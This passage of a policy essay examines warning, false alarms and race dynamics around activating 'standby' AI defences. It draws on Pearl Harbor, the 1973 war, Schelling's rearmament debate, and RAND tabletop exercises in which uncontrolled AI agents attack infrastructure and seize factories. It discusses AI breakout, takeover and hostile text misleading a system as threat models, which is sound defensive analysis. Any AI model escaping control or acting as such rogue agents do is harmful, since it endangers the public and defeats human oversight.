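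Others expect a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would set off an intelligence explosion and surpass every human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. On that forecast, chips and data centres could remain useful signs for many years. But a 20% chance within about two years is high for anyone whose plans depend on long warning. Outsiders would also struggle to tell which forecast was coming true, because they cannot see how fast research is moving inside a secretive laboratory.

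Part of this dispute is out of date for attacks on computer networks, because GPT-6.2 Astra can already take over a hardened network. Its developer could break out as soon as it removed the safeguards, and a thief could do so as soon as they stole the weights. Everyone else may have to wait a few months for a comparable open-weight model. Defenders can count on a month of warning only against this last group.

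## From warning to action

A month of warning helps only if somebody starts mobilizing when the warning arrives. Governments have often had good evidence of a coming attack and done too little about it. Scholars have been explaining why since the 1960s.

### Signals, noise and disbelief

The United States had plenty of evidence before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941. Its codebreakers were reading Japanese diplomatic messages, and on 27 November the Navy sent its Pacific commanders an explicit war warning, which listed likely targets in South-East Asia but did not mention Hawaii. Roberta Wohlstetter's book *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), which *Non-State-Led Strategic Surprise and U.S. Foreign Policy* calls the seminal analysis, explains the failure to anticipate the attack by separating signals from noise. A signal is evidence that points to the real danger. Noise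 is everything else that arrives with it, including evidence of dangers that never materialize. The signals are easy to pick out afterwards, when everyone knows which evidence mattered.

Richard Betts's *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) argues that leaders often dismiss correct estimates, and that this causes more of the major failures than analysts missing the data. His *Surprise Attack* makes the same case from Pearl Harbor, Korea and three Arab-Israeli conflicts. Leaders are tempted to wait because they may have better information tomorrow, while mobilizing costs money today and may provoke the other side. Betts doubts that reform can fix this. If analysts always assume the worst, for example, leaders either mobilize constantly or stop listening.

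Cynthia Grabo, who spent most of her career on strategic warning for the US government, describes a similar problem in *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002). She recalls someone pointing out at a meeting that analysts using her methods had correctly forecast both North Korea's attack in 1950 and China's intervention. A newcomer replied that the analysts couldn't have done a very good job, because no one had believed them. In her view, "warning does not exist until it has been conveyed to the policymaker", who must also know that he has been warned. By that standard, the alert that OpenAI's staff saw in June 2026 was not yet a warning to the company's leaders.

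Grabo's book treats warning as a judgement about what an adversary intends, which facts alone cannot settle. Facts about capability help most when an attacker has to build something up first, such as an army on a border. A rival with a finished AI in reserve always has the capability, so a warning about it has to rest almost entirely on evidence of intentions. Such evidence is harder to get than evidence of capability, and a doubtful leader can dismiss it more easily.

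### Israel in 1973

Israel's defence in 1973 depended on mobilizing its reserves, because its standing army was small. Its plans assumed that military intelligence would give at least 48 hours' notice to do so.

In May 1973 Egypt seemed to be preparing for war. Israel's chief of staff, David Elazar, took the danger more seriously than the intelligence branch did. Israel raised its readiness at considerable expense, but no attack came. By October, the Israeli command thought an attack less likely than it had in May, according to a note in Betts's article. Elazar complained that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers because they had been right the last time.

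At about 4 a.m. on Saturday 6 October, Israel learned from a well-placed Egyptian source that war would begin that evening. The prime minister, Golda Meir, approved a large call-up a little after 9 a.m. Egypt and Syria attacked at about 2 p.m. The final warning came about ten hours before the attack, but the decision took half of that time, leaving the reserves five hours instead of 48.

The false alarm in May may not have been entirely false. As Betts notes, an attacker who sees that the victim is ready may cancel the attack, which makes a correct warning look like a mistake. An owner who activates a standby AI and sees nothing happen would likewise not know whether the activation had prevented an attack or wasted money. Either way, the next request to activate would meet more resistance.

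### Why most alarms are false

Betts also repeats a story about a man who worked in the research department of the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950. Every year worried colleagues predicted war, and every year he denied it. He said he was wrong only twice, but his forecasts were useless because he missed both world wars.

The worriers had such a hard time because most alarms can be false when the event they warn of is rare, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a rival has a 0.2% chance of breaking out in any given month. An indicator, such as an unexplained shift of computing power, fires in 80% of months with a breakout and in 5% of months without one. In 10,000 months there would be 20 breakouts, and the indicator would catch 16 of them. It would also fire in 499 of the 9,980 months without a breakout. Of the 515 alarms, 16 would be right, or about 3%.

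The indicator is still informative, since an alarm raises the probability of a breakout from 0.2% to 3%. But a leader who hears the alarm will be right to think it is probably false, and after several false alarms the staff will think so too. In *Warning Intelligence*, Grabo lists this "cry-wolf syndrome" among the hazards of warning work.

If a second indicator has the same error rates and errs independently of the first, both fire in 64% of real breakouts (0.8 × 0.8) but in only 0.25% of quiet months (0.05 × 0.05). An alarm that requires both is correct about 34% of the times it goes off.

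Waiting for the second indicator takes time, however. Suppose the first one fires 45 days before the attack and each further one fires 20 days after the last. The second then leaves 25 days, but the typical owner in the earlier example needs 31 days to get a system out of cold storage and start isolating machines.

| Indicators required | Chance that an alarm is right | Breakouts missed | False alarms per century | Days left before the attack | Enough for a cold reserve? |
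|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3% | 20% | 60 | 45 | Yes |
| Two | 34% | 36% | 3 | 25 | No |
| Three | 89% | 49% | Fewer than 1 | 5 | No |

The owner of the cold reserve can act in time only by responding to an alarm that is wrong 97% of the time. A warm reserve needs about five hours, so its owner could wait for all three indicators to agree and still have most of five days to spare. But that owner would miss about half of all breakouts, because requiring all three to agree also filters out real ones.

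The second indicator is worth much less if it isn't independent of the first. A fast-growing company may buy chips, put up buildings and hire researchers in the same quarter for harmless reasons. If the second indicator also fired in half of the quiet months when the first did, an alarm from both would be right only about 5% of the time. A satellite picture and a whistleblower's report are more likely to be independent than two satellite pictures.

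A deliberate attacker can also make the indicators' track record misleading. Axelrod points out in *The Rational Timing of Surprise* that using a means of surprise usually risks revealing it, so an actor may do best to save it for a more important event. A rival could likewise hold back its best methods of concealment. Indicators that worked well in several minor incidents may then fail in the one that the owner built the reserve for.

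### An exercise with an unknown attacker

People who agree that an attack is under way may still disagree about who is behind it. The RAND exercise mentioned earlier, "Robot Insurgency", shows how much can depend on the answer. Smith and colleagues ran it four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, in two-hour sessions with 11 to 14 participants each. Of the 50 participants in total, 17 were current or former US officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

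In the first of two turns, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, investigators have confirmed that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading worldwide and have begun taking over factories, and nobody knows what their goals are.

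All four groups spent the first turn arguing about who was behind the attack, because each answer called for a different response. If it was China, participants considered the attack an act of war and wanted to move quickly to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they thought they would need China's help at once to lock down networks, which the United States could hardly ask for while mobilizing against China.

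Participants said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards more aggressive and disruptive measures. They also looked for "no-regret" responses, which make sense whoever the attacker is. These included strengthening the defences of vital infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. In every run, some participants also wanted plans for rapidly developing and deploying AI for cyberdefence, and all four groups wanted a way to strike back at the rogue agents.

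The exercise is good evidence of which questions officials would ask, but it can't show how long it would take to answer them. The organizers wrote the one-week delay into the story and then supplied the correct answer. A real investigation might take longer, or produce only a probable answer. The public learned the source of the Hugging Face intrusion only after ten days.

RAND has since used a similar format in Europe. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, report on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials in each. In the exercise, criminals exploit FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for cyberattacks. Officials have a different first move in this scenario, since a government can presumably press the developer of a model it backs to restrict access.

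Whether the attacker must be identified before a standby AI is used depends on where the AI would work. A company can use one to isolate its own infected machines without knowing who infected them, but a government that sends AI agents into foreign networks needs to know who the attacker is, because a mistake could start the conflict it was trying to prevent.

### The race to activate first

Activation may also look like preparation for an attack. If two rivals each keep an autonomous system in reserve, and each thinks the other may be about to activate its own, both have a reason to activate theirs first.

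Thomas Schelling, the economist who shaped much of Cold War deterrence theory, described the nuclear version of this race in *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009). He argues that abolishing the weapons would leave many countries able to rebuild them. He compares these countries to Switzerland, which he says does not really have an army but could have one tomorrow if it decided to today. The important measure is therefore how many weapons a government could produce and how soon.

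Once a major war seemed possible, each government would have to assume that the others had started rebuilding nuclear weapons, and would start too. The first to finish could bomb its rivals' laboratories or demand that inspectors be let in to dismantle them. Schelling writes that "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis", and expects a dozen or so countries to keep hair-trigger plans for rebuilding, with regular drills and targets chosen in advance.

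Another example, again with invented numbers, shows how little suspicion it takes to start such a race. If neither owner activates, neither loses anything. An owner who activates while the rival holds back loses 1, from the expense and the risk of accidents. If both activate, each loses 4. An owner who holds back while the rival activates loses 10. Activating is then the better choice if the owner thinks the rival is more than one in seven (about 14%) likely to activate. An alarm from two independent indicators, right 34% of the time, would be more than enough. The rival can do the same calculation and knows that the owner can too. Neither owner gains anything by going first in this example, so each activates only out of fear that the other will.

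Replying to Schelling in *Shared responsibilities for nuclear disarmament*, Scott Sagan (2009) accepts the danger but thinks the ability to rearm can also steady a crisis, because each state will know that if it rushes to rearm, others may do so as well. This works only if states can monitor each other well enough that none can start unobserved. In the example, suppose an owner can see the rival start and catch up quickly, so that going second means a loss of 5 instead of 10. The owner should then activate only if the chance is above 50%.

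In *Freezer Burn, Part II*, Alex Bollfrass (2009) challenges a different premise. Bollfrass doubts that a handful of bombs could decide a major war, because wars usually end when armies are defeated, not when cities are destroyed. If being first to rearm brings less advantage than Schelling supposes, governments have less reason to hurry. Bollfrass also expects countries that had managed to disarm to be on better terms than today's rivals. That expectation is reasonable for a world that has agreed to disarm, but it doesn't carry over to owners of standby AI, who may have made no agreement with one another.

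There is some historical support for both sides. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* reports eighteen cases between 1942 and 2000 in which a country seriously considered a preventive attack on an adversary's nuclear plants. The pressure to act early is evidently real, though a country that considers an attack may not launch one. In *Influence Without Arms*, Fuhrmann concludes from more evidence that the ability to build a bomb strengthens deterrence but also sets off conflicts and arms races.

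Standby AI differs from the nuclear case mainly in speed and visibility. Schelling guessed that India, which had already tested a device, might need a few weeks or less to produce weapons. A warm AI reserve could start within hours and without any outward sign. The steadying effect Sagan describes requires each side to see the other start and have time to respond, and probably neither condition holds for standby AI.

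It may also be impossible to tell a defending agent from an attacking one. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military uses of AI are often functionally identical. Another contributor, Karl Mueller, points out that stability depends on what leaders believe about a rival's technology, regardless of what it can actually do. A harmless reserve might therefore still frighten a neighbouring state into acting.

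Schelling recalls that Cold War strategists wanted two partly contradictory things from any increase in readiness. It should go unnoticed, so as not to alarm the enemy, but also be so visible that the enemy could see when it was not happening. Activating an AI capability is invisible, so it achieves only the first aim. An owner can prepare without alarming anyone, but cannot rule out that a rival has already prepared.

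A rival might attack the reserve itself instead of racing to activate its own. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Sabotage works best against a project that is still training its model, because a finished model can exist in many copies.

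An attacker could also target the hardware and credentials needed to run the copies. Schelling worried about proposals to store warheads apart from their missiles, because an enemy could then disable the weapon by hitting either part or the route between them. A cold AI reserve has the same weakness if its model is stored in one vault, its hardware does other work elsewhere and a single office holds the credentials. Deleting the credentials would disable the reserve just as destroying the vault would. Complete, separate copies, each with its own hardware and local credentials, would limit the damage from being attacked first and so make it less urgent to start the reserve early.

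Owners could also try to reassure each other. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States might convince adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Promises alone are weak, since a government's aims can change with its staff, and a large enough advantage might tempt even a government that made them sincerely. Patell and Guest see more hope in steps that make aggression difficult or impossible. For a standby defender, that could mean agents that run only on the owner's machines and have no tools for breaking into others. A sceptical rival would still want to check this, and the owner might refuse, as Daley's argument about inspections suggests.

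Agreed rules would help a little. Michael O'Hanlon, writing for Brookings (2012), wanted any treaty abolishing nuclear weapons to set out clearly how major powers might rearm if somebody broke it. Two owners of standby AI could similarly agree in advance which events would justify activation and whom each would call first. RAND's participants wanted a back channel to China for much the same reason.

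### Cheap responses to an uncertain warning

Full activation on an alarm with a 3% chance of being real would usually be a mistake, but many smaller steps would not. With one indicator, the owner responds about 32 times for every real breakout it catches (515 alarms for 16 breakouts), so a response is worth making if it prevents harm of more than 32 times its cost in a real breakout. With two indicators, the multiple falls to about three. A $200,000 test makes sense on one indicator if it would prevent more than $6.4 million of harm in a real breakout. A $2 million shutdown would need to prevent $64 million of harm on one indicator, but only about $6 million on two.

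RAND's participants did not estimate how much time their no-regret responses would save. The table applies the earlier estimates for the typical owner.

| Step | Time it saves | What a false alarm costs | Can the owner undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put somebody with authority to decide on call | Part of 2 days | A few disturbed nights | Yes |
| Load the system, with no power to act | 1 day | Computing power that other work could use | Yes, at once |
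| Agree permissions and create disabled accounts | 5 days | Staff time, and accounts an intruder might steal | Yes, by deleting them |
| Connect the system and let it read data | 2 days | Some risk that hostile text misleads it | Mostly |
| Repeat the full test | 14 days | Staff and computing time | There is little to undo |
| Disconnect backups and vital systems | None, but the attack may take longer to do serious harm | Slower work or lost services | Yes, usually within hours |
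| Let the system act on its own | The last 7 days, if the owner also skips the staged rollout | Damage from faults, and possibly a rival's response | Only partly |

The 22 days of preparation, from loading to testing, give the system no power to act. The preparation is also hard for a rival to see, so it is unlikely to start a race.

These steps largely solve the problem of waiting for a second indicator. In the earlier example, an owner who did nothing until day 20 had 25 days left and needed 31, so the reserve took effect six days after the attack began. If the owner instead starts the 22 days of preparation when the first indicator fires, only two days of preparation remain when the second indicator confirms it on day 20. The decision then takes two days and the staged rollout seven, so the reserve is ready on day 31, two weeks before the attack. Starting early means preparing unnecessarily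 about once every 20 months, but each of those rounds also serves as a drill.

Disconnecting vital systems, by contrast, buys time for whatever response follows. An intruder can't wipe a backup that no network reaches. A company can unplug its backups for a few days with almost no disruption, as long as it reconnects them before they go out of date. A power company that cuts its control room off from its office network loses some convenience. Cutting off systems in constant use, such as a hospital's patient records, is far more disruptive. Before any alarm, owners should work out how disruptive it would be to disconnect each system, because RAND's participants didn't know what to unplug first, or whether the government could shut down the right systems at all.

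Someone also has to decide which alarms trigger which steps. A paper from the CIA's Sherman Kent Center argues that strategic warning should be a task for the whole government, not just intelligence agencies. The people who would have to start the reserve could therefore help choose the indicators. They could also agree beforehand that one alarm starts the preparation and two bring the decision to a named person within an hour. In October 1973, Elazar had to win his argument again, with his record from May against him. A standing rule would have spared him the argument over the first, cheap steps, though Meir would still have had to decide on the call-up.
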